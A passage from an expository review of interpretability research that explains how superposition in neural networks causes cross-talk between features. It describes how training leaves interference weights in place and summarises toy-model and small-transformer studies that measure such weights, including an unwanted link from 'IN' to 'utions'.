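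Real language models may also reserve space for important features. Gurnee and colleagues found neurons that seemed to respond only to French text, or only to code in a particular programming language. Fixing one of the French neurons at zero in the smallest Pythia model (70 million parameters) increased the loss on French text by 8% on average and barely changed the loss on other text. In a model with 6.9 billion parameters, the increase was only 0.2%. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that it is very difficult to prove that a neuron has no other function, because it could also respond to something too rare to appear in a sample.

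### When overlap helps

Elhage and colleagues also trained toy models on features that tend to occur together rather than independently. With enough space, the networks stored these features along orthogonal directions. With less space, they placed the features close together, which made the cross-talk between them positive. With even less, they merged the features into a single direction. Features that never occurred together tended to end up in opposite directions, where the ReLU removes all the cross-talk.

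Prieto and colleagues studied correlations from real text using word-list networks, which have the same form as the toy model. Each of the 10,000 features represents whether a particular common word appears in a passage of Wikipedia.

When words are correlated, cross-talk between them can help reconstruct their counts. Suppose the counts vary around their averages in at most m independent patterns. A linear network of width m can then restore them exactly, and the cross-talk on word i equals (1 − ‖w_i‖²) times its value. If the squared length of w_i is 0.3, the word supplies 30% of its own readout and the words that accompany it supply the other 70%. Real text fits this description only approximately, so some harmful cross-talk remains for the ReLU and the bias to filter out.

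Both mechanisms showed up in the readout of single words. When "Christmas" was the only word in the input, the network's output for it was about 0.2 instead of 1. The surrounding words improved this value in 81% of the test passages that contained the word. The network could barely recover "Beatles" on its own, but in context its output accounted for more than half of the word's variance. When related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias mostly prevented a false reading. The drawback is that a word in unusual surroundings, such as "Christmas" in an otherwise unrelated passage, gets only a weak readout.

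The number of available dimensions determines which mechanism dominates. In a smaller experiment with 12 artificial features whose correlations followed a yearly cycle, a ReLU network with fewer than six dimensions arranged the features in a circle, with those that often occurred together next to each other. With six to ten dimensions, it arranged them in pairs pointing in opposite directions and filtered out the cross-talk. With 12 dimensions, each feature had its own dimension.

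Weight decay, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights, favours helpful overlap. A network that stores d separate features and filters out their cross-talk needs directions of length about 1, so its squared weights add up to about d. The linear solution that uses correlations needs a total of only m, the number of dimensions. For 10,000 words in 1,000 dimensions, that total is a tenth as large. In experiments by Prieto and colleagues, related words formed clear clusters at a width of 200. The clusters weakened at a width of 800 but returned with weight decay.

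Helpful overlap may be widespread, because developers commonly train language models with weight decay and researchers have found similar clusters in these models. Prieto and colleagues also found clusters in a small transformer, although they trained it on the closely related task of listing the words it had seen so far. They do not have a full theory of when each mechanism dominates.

These results make overlap a poor sign of an accidental association, since it may reflect a real pattern in the data. But even helpful overlap can blur distinctions. Words that the network restored badly were still near related words, so a network may represent that a passage is about medicine but be unable to recover the specific medical term.

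### How the loss function changes the result

The toy model and the word-list networks minimised squared error. Shi and colleagues review a series of experiments on a different task, which shows that the choice of loss can determine whether features share neurons at all. In the original experiment, by Braun and colleagues (2025), a network with 50 neurons had to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 sparse inputs. It reached a lower loss than a network that handled 50 inputs perfectly and ignored the other 50. Braun and colleagues took this as evidence that the first network was computing more functions than it had neurons.

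Bhagat and colleagues (2026) found that the advantage depended instead on how the original network mixed its inputs. The network included a fixed random embedding and a connection that carried the input past the neurons, which together made the task equivalent to producing ReLU(f) + Mf, where M is a matrix that mixes the inputs. When they set M to zero, the advantage disappeared, even in a network first trained with the mixing. They ran each setting only once and did not fully explain how the network used the mixing, but the control makes the original interpretation doubtful.

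Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained networks on the task without the mixing and varied the exponent of the loss. With squared error, the network handled half of the inputs and ignored the rest. The standard deviation of the error across inputs was 0.999 times the mean error, and this ratio would be 1 if half the errors were zero and the other half were equal. With exponents from 2.5 to 8, the ratio was between 0.028 and 0.046, so all 100 inputs had nearly the same error.

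A higher exponent in the loss gives one large error more weight relative to several moderate ones. Suppose a network can either handle one input perfectly and make an error of 1 on another, or make an error of 0.75 on both. Under squared error, the first option has a loss of 1 and the second about 1.13, so dropping an input is better. With fourth powers, the losses are 1 and about 0.63, so sharing is better.

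The network trained with fourth powers did share its neurons, using five to seven for each input, with each neuron serving ten to twelve inputs. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tested this by moving the activation pattern of one input onto the neurons of another. In every pair they tested, the second input's output became the largest. Because of the sharing, however, the outputs rose only about 0.81 times as fast as they should have.

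Squared error does not always prevent sharing. The toy model of Elhage and colleagues was trained with it and still showed plenty of sharing, but that network only had to reconstruct its inputs, while this one had to compute a new function of each. The effect of a loss function may therefore depend on what the network has to do with its features. Language models usually train on yet another loss, the negative logarithm of the probability they give to the correct next token.

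## Why training leaves some cross-talk in place

Training changes a network only where the change lowers the average loss on the training data. An unwanted connection between two features can therefore survive if its source feature is rarely active, its effect never reaches the output, it shares parameters with connections the network needs, or it does harm only on combinations of features that the training data lacks. The evidence for these four reasons varies in strength, and much of it comes from small models.

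A feature usually affects a later feature or an output token through several matrices rather than a single parameter. Multiplying these matrices gives one number for each pair, called a virtual weight, or link for short. In the toy model, the links are the entries of WᵀW, so an unwanted link is the same as an overlap. Researchers call a link an interference weight if it is useless or harmful and exists only because many links pass through the same narrow layer.

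### Links from rarely active features

Suppose a linear readout of feature i picks up feature j with strength M_ij, the inner product of the readout vector v_i and the direction w_j. Shi and colleagues give a general formula for the expected squared error of linear readouts. For independent and rarely active features, it implies that the link from j to i adds approximately

P(j active) × M_ij² × E[f_j² | j active] × I_i

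to the expected loss, where I_i is the importance of feature i. The approximation ignores inputs on which several features are active at once. If the readout uses the feature's own direction, M_ij is simply the overlap.

A link of strength 0.1 from a feature with value 1 to a target of importance 1 adds 0.0001 to the average loss if the feature is active on 1% of inputs, but only 0.00000001 if it is active on one input in a million. The gradient, which determines how far a training step moves each parameter, shrinks in the same proportion. If every link had its own parameter, plain gradient descent would need 10,000 times as many steps to halve the strength of the rarer link.

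When a readout uses the feature directions themselves, two overlapping features can each cause false readings of the other. Training therefore still corrects an overlap between a rare feature and a common one, because the common feature keeps producing false readings of the rare one. Overlap adds the least to the training loss when both features are rare. With separate readout vectors, the link from one feature to another can differ in strength from the link back, so a link from a rare feature to a common one can remain after training.

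*Scaling Laws for Gradient Descent and Sign Descent for Linear Bigram Models* (2025) offers some support from a simple language model that predicts each token from the one before it. Word frequencies roughly follow Zipf's law, by which the hundredth most common word occurs about a hundredth as often as the most common one. With such frequencies, training needs more steps as the vocabulary grows. Sign descent, which uses only the sign of each gradient and moves every parameter by the same amount, scales better than plain gradient descent if its step size is well chosen. The slow correction of rare links therefore depends partly on the optimiser. Adam, which is used to train many language models, also evens out the steps, but across parameters rather than across the links that share them.

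Sharing parameters also changes how fast a network learns. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to reproduce 1,024 features whose frequencies fell off steeply. When the network had a dimension for each feature, it learned the common features first. Partway through training, it had learned about 400 and made little progress on the rest. When it had fewer dimensions than features, the errors on common and rare features fell together, because training on either kind updated the same parameters.

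The formula gives only the strength of the push from a link's own errors, but the link also moves with every other push on the parameters it shares. Chen and colleagues kept the feature directions random and fixed, so training could not move two features apart. Their result may not apply to overlaps that training can change.

### Links whose effect never reaches the output

A language model gives each token t a score z_t, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities:

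p_t = exp(z_t) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

(Here p_t is the probability of a token, not how often a feature is active.) The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct next token, which equals log Σ_k exp(z_k) minus the logit of that token. Differentiating with respect to z_t gives p_t − y_t, where y_t is 1 if t is the correct token and 0 otherwise. A link of strength u from a source s adds u·f_s to z_t, so by the chain rule the average gradient on the link is

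E[f_s (p_t − y_t)]

If t never follows s in the training data, y_t is 0 whenever s is active, and the gradient reduces to E[f_s p_t]. For a source that takes no negative values, this is positive, so gradient descent always weakens the link. But the gradient is proportional to p_t, so it nearly vanishes if other paths through the network have already made t very improbable.

Suppose an unwanted link adds 2 to the logit of a wrong token. If the token would otherwise have a probability of 1%, the link raises this to about 7% and increases the loss by 0.06. If the token would otherwise have a probability of one in 100 million, the link still multiplies it by about seven, but the loss rises by only 0.00000006, about a million times less than in the first case.

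*Lost in Backpropagation* (Godey and Artzi, 2026) gives the same gradient for a whole language model. For each pair of a context and a token, the gradient is the context's frequency multiplied by the difference between the token's predicted and observed probabilities. A link from a rare source to an implausible token therefore gets very little correction, because both the frequency and the difference are small.

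Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) use the same factor in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, published in Transformer Circuits Thread, an online series by researchers at Anthropic. They estimate how much a link changes the output probabilities as ½u²E[f_s² p_t(1 − p_t)], which is close to zero for an implausible token even if u is large. One such link in their model runs from "IN" to "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data.

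Training can put no pressure at all on a link between hidden features. If a bias and a ReLU turn the link's false reading into 0, making the link slightly stronger or weaker doesn't change the loss. Olah and colleagues found a pattern consistent with this in a fully trained toy model whose features were each active on 0.1% of inputs. The unwanted links formed no clean geometric arrangement, but none exceeded a certain value, as one would expect if training corrects only the links whose false readings aren't removed by the bias and ReLU.

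The gradient argument is the most secure of the four because it follows directly from the loss function. Its one gap is that training often includes weight decay, which shrinks parameters whether or not they affect the output. If each link had its own parameter, weight decay would remove the links that have no effect.

### Many links, few parameters

Turner and colleagues trained a language model with a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and a width of 256. On the most direct path through the model, each input token s has an embedding vector e_s, each output token t has an output vector o_t, and the link from s to t is the inner product ⟨e_s, o_t⟩. This path has 4,096 × 4,096 links, or about 16.8 million, but the two sets of vectors contain only 2 × 4,096 × 256 numbers, or about 2.1 million. Of these numbers, 256² (65,536) are redundant, because a change of coordinates inside the layer alters all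 the vectors but none of the links. That leaves about 2.03 million free parameters, or about one for every eight links.

There are even more links per parameter in the whole model. Turner and colleagues count about 331 million links for 2.9 million parameters, including the links that pass through attention and through estimated features.

Training can't adjust one of these links alone. It can move e_s, which also changes the links from s to other tokens, or o_t, which also changes the links from other tokens to t. At an optimum, the pushes on each shared parameter cancel. If g_st is the gradient on the link from s to t, the condition for e_s is

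Σ_t g_st o_t = 0

These 256 equations, one for each dimension, involve 4,096 gradients, so they can hold even when most of the gradients are nonzero. Wherever g_st is positive, weakening only the link between s and t would lower the loss, but any change to e_s or o_t that weakens this link also changes others.

A constructed example with a single parameter a shows how little correction may result. One feature is active on 1% of inputs and should produce an output of 1, and it produces a. Another is active on 0.1% of inputs and should produce 0, but because it shares the parameter it produces 0.3a. The expected squared error is

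0.01(a − 1)² + 0.001(0.3a)²

and its minimum is at a ≈ 0.991. Training has then converged completely, and the unwanted output is still 0.297, about 99% of what it would be without any correction. A real network has many parameters and can often find a better arrangement, but with eight links to each free parameter it cannot do so for all of them.

Godey and Artzi show that the limit also applies to each training step. To a first approximation, a step of gradient descent changes the table of logits (with a row for each context and a column for each token) by a matrix whose rank is at most twice the width, which would be 512 in the small model. They prove that, under mild assumptions about the data, the change that would lower the loss fastest has a rank equal or close to the size of the vocabulary.

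In measurements on models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Qwen3 families, 95–99% of the gradient's norm (its overall size) disappeared at the output matrix as the gradient passed from the logits back to the rest of the network. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, the part that remained still pointed the right way for the correct token but was noisier for tokens with a low predicted probability. The correction for links to implausible tokens is therefore weak at the logits and becomes distorted on its way to the earlier layers.

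Narrow width makes some loss of gradient unavoidable, but the loss may not have to be this large, because a fairly small number of directions carried 50–70% of the gradient and the output matrices did not line up with them. The measurement also leaves out updates to the output matrix itself, which do not have to pass through that matrix. We can therefore infer from the parameter count that training must compromise between links, but not how harmful the compromises are.

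### Combinations that training does not cover

The loss is an average over the training data, so a combination of features that never occurs there adds nothing to it. An example with invented numbers shows how this can leave cross-talk in place. A readout has a bias of −0.2 and a ReLU, so it outputs 0 for any input up to 0.2. Three features, each with value 1 when active, each overlap with the target direction by 0.08. When the target feature is absent, any two of them give an input of 0.16 and the output is 0, but all three give 0.24 and the output is 0.04. If the three are never active together in the training data, the loss does not penalize this error.

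| Active features | Cross-talk | Output after the filter |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.08 | 0 |
| Two | 0.16 | 0 |
| Three | 0.24 | 0.04 |

If each feature is active independently with probability 0.001, all three are active together on one input in 10⁹, so their combined leak of 0.04 adds 1.6 × 10⁻¹² to the expected squared error. Without the filter, the three features acting one at a time would add about 2 × 10⁻⁵, roughly ten million times as much. Training therefore strongly reduces the cross-talk from single features but has almost no effect on the leak that occurs when all three are active, even though a person can write a single prompt that contains all three.

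Training generally limits such sums. In a layer with 10,000 features of this kind, about ten are active on an average input, and they form more than a hundred groups of three. If the sums for typical groups exceeded the threshold, the loss would be high, so training keeps them below it. A particular group's sum can still exceed the threshold, because each group occurs too rarely to add much to the loss.

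Wilkinson and Anley state the general hypothesis in *A Preliminary Investigation Into Interpretable Adversarial Attacks Through Feature Interference in Superposition*, written for the security company NCC Group. They propose that networks learn to compensate for cross-talk between features that tend to occur together in training. In their account, networks receive little training signal about other combinations, so cross-talk from those may add up until later layers treat an absent feature as present. They acknowledge that demonstrating this in a small toy model is very different from demonstrating it in a frontier model.

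A toy experiment by Olah and colleagues shows that training treats combinations of features that never occur in the data differently from those that do. They divided 200 features into two sets of 100 and made two features active at a time, always from the same set. The links between the two sets varied more widely than those within a set, and some were strongly negative. The ReLU cancels the effect of the negative links as long as features from the two sets never occur together. If they did, they would weaken or cancel each other's readouts. The likely error here is a missed feature, rather than a false one as in the example with three sources.

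Training does not penalise errors on combinations of features that never appear in the training data, but it is much less certain that large networks misread those combinations as a result. A filter learned on common combinations also works on new ones if their total cross-talk stays below the filter's threshold, and many random contributions to that total partly cancel.

### Whether longer training would remove the remainder

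The four reasons partly describe unfinished training, which more steps or more data would complete, but a layer's width also sets limits that no amount of training can change. One limit is the minimum total overlap between features when a layer stores more of them than it has dimensions.

*Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* (2017) proved that a similar limit applies to a language model's predictions. If the table of true log-probabilities for every token in every context has a rank that exceeds the model's width by more than 1, the model predicts wrong probabilities in at least one context, whatever its parameters. It is a hypothesis that natural language has such a high rank, but a plausible one, because vocabularies are usually many times larger than the width.

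Neither limit implies that the remaining errors are serious. The bound on overlap does not limit how much of it a nonlinear readout can filter out. Godey and Artzi prove that two dimensions are enough to give the most likely token its correct probability to any desired precision, however large the vocabulary. The unavoidable prediction errors can therefore fall on unlikely tokens. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) identifies the narrow output layer as a likely source of errors on these tokens. These errors may help explain why generated text is more coherent when sampling discards tokens below a certain probability.

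Other unwanted links are probably due to incomplete training. Turner and colleagues trained their small model on about 98 million tokens, using each once, and its loss was still falling when training stopped. That is fewer than six tokens for every link on the direct path, so a harmful link in this model could be strong because of too little training time or data, as well as because of the model's width. Olah and colleagues found that toy models resembled real language models more closely when they were undertrained, but interference weights also remained in the toy models they trained to convergence.

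Chen and colleagues' narrow networks show both effects in a single training run. In the middle of training, doubling the training time roughly halved the part of the loss that training could still remove. The loss later levelled off above zero, whereas in theory it would keep falling to zero in a network with a dimension for every feature. The feature directions were random and fixed, which may have made the final loss higher than in a network that can arrange its own features.

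Training also fails to remove some errors that a network is wide enough to avoid. Godey and Artzi trained a transformer with a width of 576 on an artificial language in which every sequence repeats a single token. Suitable weights can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero for any vocabulary size. The model learned the task well with small vocabularies, but with a vocabulary of 131,072 tokens it did not succeed at any learning rate they tried.

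When Godey and Artzi gave the trained model one token to continue, it produced a string of mostly unrelated tokens. A shortage of examples is unlikely to explain this, because even with this vocabulary, each token appeared about 300 times on average in the training data. Godey and Artzi attribute the result to the gradient lost at the output matrix.

More data would help with combinations that are merely rare, but the number of possible combinations grows much faster than any data set. A network that trains for longer may also learn to store more rare features, which would take up some of the space it had gained.

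Giving every link its own parameter and continuing training on the same data would be the most direct way to separate the effect of width from that of unfinished training. Olah and colleagues expect this to eliminate interference weights. They caution that estimated features are often slightly mixed, so removing the last of these weights might require a small penalty on the links. The enlarged network could also learn connections that the original never had, or change the features themselves. The procedure is impractical for large models because the number of links grows with the square of the number of features.

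## False associations found in the weights of small models

If cross-talk creates links that the training data does not support, some of them should be visible in a trained network's weights, without running it on unusual inputs. Researchers at Anthropic looked for such links in two studies, using networks small enough to test connections one at a time. Olah and colleagues used toy networks whose correct connections they knew in advance, and Turner and colleagues used a small language model trained on real text.

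### Connections in superposition

Virtual weights are the effective connections between features. If feature i adds w_i to a narrow layer and a later feature j reads that layer along v_j, the virtual weight from i to j is the inner product ⟨v_j, w_i⟩. If matrices M_1 and M_2 act on the activations in between, the virtual weight is v_jᵀM_2M_1w_i. To test a virtual weight on its own, researchers write out the whole table of these products, set its entry to zero and recompute the output.

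Overlapping features produce unwanted entries in this table. In the earlier two-dimensional example, every linear readout of "French" also responded to "dog" or "recipe". If a model uses such a readout to raise the logit of "le", "le" also gets a virtual weight from at least one of the other two features.

A connection between two narrow layers can spread at both ends. Suppose a matrix implements a single intended connection of strength a, which reads feature i along w_i and writes output k along o_k. If a later layer reads each output along its own vector, the virtual weight from another feature j to another output l is

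a ⟨w_i, w_j⟩ ⟨o_k, o_l⟩

When vectors have length 1 and overlaps of 0.2, an intended connection of weight a also produces unintended ones, with weight 0.2a if they share one end with it and 0.04a if they share neither. Every other intended connection adds smaller weights in the same way, and the observed virtual weight is the sum of all these contributions. Researchers call this weight superposition. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) points out that knowing the exact features wouldn't remove the unintended connections, because the features would still be connected through the same narrow layer.

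### A network with known connections

Olah and colleagues returned to the toy model of Elhage and colleagues, which compresses a list of feature values and then restores it. Viewed as a circuit, the network should connect each feature to itself with a weight of 1 and to no other feature.

Their network stored 100 features in 20 dimensions, and each feature was active on 2% of inputs. The table of virtual weights, WᵀW, has 10,000 entries, of which 100 should be 1 and 9,900 should be 0. Twenty dimensions cannot produce such a table. If every feature direction had length 1, the lower bound on total overlap would put the typical size of an unwanted weight at 0.2 or more.

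The note discusses two definitions of an interference weight. One treats each observed weight as the sum of an ideal weight and a remainder, and calls the remainder interference. The other uses ΔL, the change in loss when researchers set the weight to zero. It counts the weight as real if the loss rises and as interference if the loss stays the same or falls.

These definitions can disagree. If the ideal weight is 1 and the network has learned 0.7, the missing 0.3 is interference under the first definition, while the whole weight is real under the second. The helpful cross-talk that Prieto and colleagues found is also hard to classify. Removing the link from "December" to "Christmas" would make their network worse, so the link is real under the second definition, although a network with a dimension for each word would not need it. Most of the experiments use the second definition, which does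 not require knowing the ideal weights.

Olah and colleagues stopped training early to make the toy network look more like a real one. They were comparing it with the one-layer language model in *Towards Monosemanticity*, an earlier Anthropic study. Researchers in that study used a sparse autoencoder to find features in the model's fully connected layer (MLP, for multilayer perceptron). They then calculated the virtual weights from each feature to every output token, known in the paper as logit weights. The signal from a feature to a token passes through the MLP's output and then through the more crowded main layer of the model, so interference can arise at both points.

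For a feature that responded to Hebrew text, most of the logit weights formed a large group around zero, while a small separate group of strongly positive weights connected the feature to tokens used in writing Hebrew. The weights in the toy network formed similar groups, with the real weights in the small group and the interference weights in the large one. The resemblance is only suggestive, because weights in the Hebrew plot are labeled by whether the token fits the researchers' interpretation of the feature, while those in the toy plot are labeled by their measured effect on the loss.

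Comparing two training runs gives better evidence. Olah and colleagues trained a second toy network with a different random seed, which changed its initial weights and the sample of training data. They plotted each virtual weight in one network against the same weight in the other. The real weights were clearly positive in both, but the interference weights were unrelated, so a pair of features with a strong unwanted link in one network could have a weak or negative link in the other. After full training, the real weights agreed perfectly, while the interference weights became more structured but still did not agree.

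One would expect this pattern if the data determines the real connections and chance determines which features interfere. Anthropic's researchers had seen a similar pattern when they compared the logit weights of two language models in the *Towards Monosemanticity* project, and it was one of the observations that first made them suspect interference.

### When real and interference weights have the same size

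In the first toy network, discarding small weights would remove most of the interference. This would work less well in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* also describes a feature for base64, a way of writing binary data as letters and digits. The feature's weights to typical base64 tokens overlapped in size with weights that looked like interference, so no size cutoff would cleanly separate the two.

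To reproduce this overlap, Olah and colleagues gave a second toy network a harder task:

y = ReLU(Ax + v)

Here x is the list of feature values, every entry of v is −0.1, and A is a random matrix of intended connections. The network compressed x with one matrix and computed y from the result with another. It had 128 features in 16 dimensions, and each feature was active on 30% of inputs. The features formed eight blocks of 16, with connections only inside a block. The note gives two figures, 10% and 50%, for the share of possible within-block connections that A contains, so either about 200 or about 1,000 of the 16,384 weights were real.

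In this network, the two kinds of weight did overlap in size, so no threshold could separate them. But this result depended on a careful choice of settings. In some settings, both training runs arranged the features in the same way, so even the interference weights matched. In others, the two runs learned very different sets of connections. The block structure helped to avoid these outcomes, but Olah and colleagues found no setting in which the overlap in size also persisted after full training. The overlap may therefore be partly due to short training.

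The matching arrangements also make comparing seeds a weaker test, because two networks may agree on a link that the data doesn't support. Disagreement between them still suggests interference.

Measuring ΔL for every weight is feasible in a toy network but not in a large model. Ten million features have 100 trillion possible connections, and Olah and colleagues worry that researchers will eventually need billions of features. They tried four cheaper ways to recognise real weights:

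- the size of the weight;
- its average contribution to the target feature;
- the same average with more emphasis on inputs where the target is strongly active;
- how often the connection does anything.

These measures looked much more promising for recovering the weights that matter most to the loss than for recovering every real weight.

They also considered treating the small network as a compressed copy of a larger one and recovering the original weights with compressed sensing. This requires each stored weight to be a sum of contributions from the original weights, which isn't always the case. Suppose a network has to double each of two features and stores them in opposite directions along one dimension. A single weight of 2 then doubles both, whereas if the compression were linear, the two original weights of 2 would add up to 4.

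Testing one weight at a time can also mislead because the effect of removing many weights together may differ from the sum of their separate effects. *Matryoshka attribution* therefore tests sets of weights in a toy network of this kind with 128 features. It ranks the virtual weights with a method that learns which ones matter, keeps the highest-ranked, sets the rest to zero and measures the loss on new data. With the best ranking, the pruned network had a lower loss than the original, so some of the removed weights were harmful as a group and not just when tested separately.

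Olah and colleagues ask readers to treat their note as early results that a colleague might share at a lab meeting, and to hold all its claims with "low confidence". They are not fully convinced, but think it likely, that alignment researchers can mostly ignore interference weights because such weights are essentially noise.

### A language model as 331 million virtual weights

Turner and colleagues looked for interference weights in the 2.9-million-parameter model described earlier, which learned from real English text and computer code. It is a single-layer transformer with four attention heads and an MLP with 1,024 neurons. Attention heads copy information from earlier tokens to the current one, and the MLP then processes the result. During training, the model's loss fell from 8.93 to about 3.33.

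The design leaves out the normalisation step that most transformers use to rescale the activations separately for each input. Without it, a connection between two points has the same strength on every input, and a fixed product of matrices describes it exactly.

Unlike the input and output tokens, the neurons in the MLP may not have clear meanings, so Turner and colleagues replaced the MLP with a transcoder that has 4,096 features. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but it predicts the MLP's output from the MLP's input instead of rebuilding its own input. This transcoder's predictions aren't perfect, so the researchers added the remaining error back for each token, which makes the expanded model reproduce the original exactly.

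The expanded model accepts 5,120 possible inputs, one for each of the 4,096 tokens and each of the 1,024 positions in a text. It has six families of virtual weights:

| Connection | Virtual weights |
|---|---|
| Input directly to output token | 21.0 million |
| Input directly to transcoder feature | 21.0 million |
| Transcoder feature to output token | 16.8 million |
| Input to output token through attention | 83.9 million |
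| Input to transcoder feature through attention | 83.9 million |
| Pairs of inputs, determining where attention goes | 104.9 million |

The last three families have separate weights for each of the four attention heads. Together, the six families contain about 331 million virtual weights.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness

A large virtual weight does not necessarily affect the model's predictions, and a weight that does affect them may improve or worsen them. Turner and colleagues therefore measure the size of each weight's effect on the output separately from its effect on the loss.

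Effectiveness estimates how far the output probabilities would move if the weight were zero. Let a_k be the amount that the weight adds to the logit of token k on a given input, and p_k the probability the model gives that token. Then

effectiveness = ½ E[Σ_k p_k a_k² − (Σ_k p_k a_k)²]

The expression in brackets is the variance of the added amounts, weighted by the output probabilities. Variance is the right quantity because adding the same number to every logit changes neither the variance nor the probabilities. The formula approximates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ. For a weight of strength u from a source s to one token t, only a_t = u f_s is nonzero, and the formula reduces to the earlier one, ½u²E[f_s² p_t(1 − p_t)].

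Weights into a transcoder feature need an extra step, because the feature may be off when its input is too low. Turner and colleagues recalculate the feature's value without the weight, then trace the change to the logits. This also detects weights whose only role is to keep a feature off.

Helpfulness is the average rise in the loss when the weight is removed. For a weight that goes straight to token t, removal divides exp(z_t) by exp(u f_s). The sum of all the exponentials then changes by a factor of 1 − p_t(1 − exp(−u f_s)), and if t is the correct token, its own logit also falls by u f_s. The average rise in the loss is therefore

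helpfulness = E[log(1 − p_t(1 − exp(−u f_s))) + u f_s y_t]

where y_t is 1 if t is the correct next token and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a weight adds 2 to a token's logit, bringing its probability to 10%. Removing the weight lowers the loss by about 0.09 when the token is wrong and raises it by about 1.91 when the token is right. The weight therefore lowers the average loss if the token is correct more than about 4.5% of the time.

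Most weights help on some tokens and hurt on others, so it takes a lot of data to tell whether a weight helps on average. Turner and colleagues estimated effectiveness for every virtual weight on about 537 million tokens. Calculating helpfulness takes more computation for weights that don't go straight to an output token, so for the whole model they measured it on random samples of weights, using a billion tokens.

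### The link from "IN" to "utions"

The main example is ACETYLCHOLINE, a neurotransmitter whose name appeared in capitals in the training text. After the token "IN", the model correctly predicts "E", even though no single part of the model ranks "E" as the best continuation.

Each of the three paths through the model gives its highest score to a different wrong token. The direct path, which combines the current token with its position, gives it to "Mrs". The attention path gives it to "ely", although the rest of the word is in capitals. The MLP path gives it to "ATION", which would produce the nonexistent term ACETYLCHOLINATION. Only "E" gets a fairly high score from all three, so it has the highest total.

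The largest direct weight from the token "IN", excluding its position, goes to "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training data. The second term in the formula for helpfulness is therefore always zero, so the weight can only make the model worse on that data.

This weight does very little damage, however, because the other paths outweigh it. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". The more effective weights look much more sensible. The top one goes to "T" and the second to "E", and "T" is the more common continuation. The other leading weights also go to plausible endings in capitals.

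Turner and colleagues believe this is the first interference weight demonstrated in a trained transformer by measuring its effect on the training loss. It is a good example of an accidental association in the weights, since nothing in the training data supports it. It is much weaker evidence for accidental associations in a model's behaviour, because the association almost never reaches the output.

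Size and effect also differ for other links. The direct weights from "IN" roughly follow a bell curve, and the median weight is about a third as large as the largest. Their effectiveness varies by a factor of ten billion, and the median effectiveness is about one ten-thousandth of the maximum. No clear gap separates effective weights from ineffective ones, so any boundary between them is partly arbitrary.

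### Features with misleading weights

For some transcoder features, the largest weights are easy to understand and also useful. One feature responds to Chinese text. Its largest positive weights go to the East Asian full stop and fragments of Chinese characters, and its strongest negative weights go to pieces of words in the Latin alphabet, such as "European". Sorting these weights by effectiveness instead of size changes little.

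Another feature responds mainly to the ends of words in European languages, especially French, but its largest weights go to tokens in Arabic script. These weights have little effect, and that effect is harmful. Sorting the weights by effectiveness moves them down the list, but some harmful weights remain among the useful ones. A researcher who looked only at the raw weights might conclude that the model had learned a link between French and Arabic.

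Large weights can also mislead when they cancel each other. A third feature responds to line breaks in repeated blocks of computer code, yet its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. The feature also gets information about position through attention, and the two contributions almost exactly cancel. Their sum never exceeds about 30% of the amount needed to activate the feature.

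The weights that matter for this feature come from line breaks and other white space. Attention supplies a positive signal when code appears earlier in the text, and strong negative weights block that signal on white space other than line breaks. Turner and colleagues could discover this only by studying the direct path and attention together. An odd-looking weight may therefore be part of a calculation that also involves attention, rather than a false association or a mistake.

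### How common harmful weights are

Turner and colleagues compared weights across the whole model by measuring the helpfulness of 1,111 of them, chosen to cover the full range of effectiveness. The least effective weights made almost no difference to the loss. In the middle of the range, some weights were helpful and others were harmful. The most effective weights were all helpful, and in each of the six families, the most effective helpful weight was at least ten times as effective as any harmful one.

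This agrees with the earlier argument about gradients, since training puts the most pressure on weights with large effects on the output. Sorting the weights by size did not separate the helpful ones nearly as well.

Removing the least effective weights increases the loss surprisingly little. The full model's loss on new text is 3.38 nats (units based on natural logarithms) per token, compared with 8.32 for assigning every token equal probability.

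| Weights removed | Increase in loss (nats per token) |
|---|---|
| 45% | 0.0001 |
| 70% | 0.011 |
| 85% | 0.070 |

Removing 85% of the virtual weights loses only about 1.4% of the improvement over guessing. When Turner and colleagues kept 1% of them, roughly the number of parameters in the original model, the loss became much worse.

The pruning experiment shows that most virtual weights contribute little, but it doesn't show that all of them are interference. In a separate random sample of 7,765 weights, 47.6% were helpful on average, 12.7% had no effect, and about 40% were harmful on average. Many of these averages are very close to zero, and for some weights the data isn't sufficient to tell whether they help or hurt.

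There are nearly as many harmful weights as helpful ones, but the harmful ones are much weaker. In this sample, the total benefit of the helpful weights is about 13 times the total harm of the harmful ones. Scaling up to all 331 million weights gives a total harm of roughly 0.5 nats per token and a total benefit of about 6.1. That much harm would be a substantial part of the model's loss. However, the whole model improves on guessing by only 4.9 nats, so the separate effects don't simply add up, and the harm estimate is probably far from exact.

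Turner and colleagues estimate that 2.4% of all virtual weights account for 90% of the total helpfulness, and 13.6% account for 99%. That 2.4% is still about eight million weights, nearly three times the number of parameters in the original model.

They suspect that the number would be smaller with a better choice of units. For example, if many tokens share a language or part of speech, a single weight between two groups could replace thousands between individual tokens. Interference would then be easier to see, but the count of interference weights would also change. The 40% figure therefore describes this way of dividing up the model and is not a general rate of false associations.

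### Narrow layers, short training and imperfect features

A harmful weight may have a cause other than superposition. Turner and colleagues argue that there would be no reason for "IN" to have a large weight to "utions" if training could set each virtual weight separately. This is plausible, but they did not train the expanded model to check.

Short training is another possible cause, since the model's loss was still falling when training stopped. Training also used no weight decay, which could have shrunk weights that had little effect on the predictions.

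Errors in the transcoder could also create apparent interference. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that several of its features are polysemantic, and that the four attention heads probably are too. If a supposed "French" feature also represents something to do with Arabic, its weights to Arabic script might be less absurd than they look. The link from "IN" to "utions" is stronger evidence of interference than the examples with transcoder features, because it connects one token directly to another without involving the transcoder or attention.

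### Unused weights in larger models

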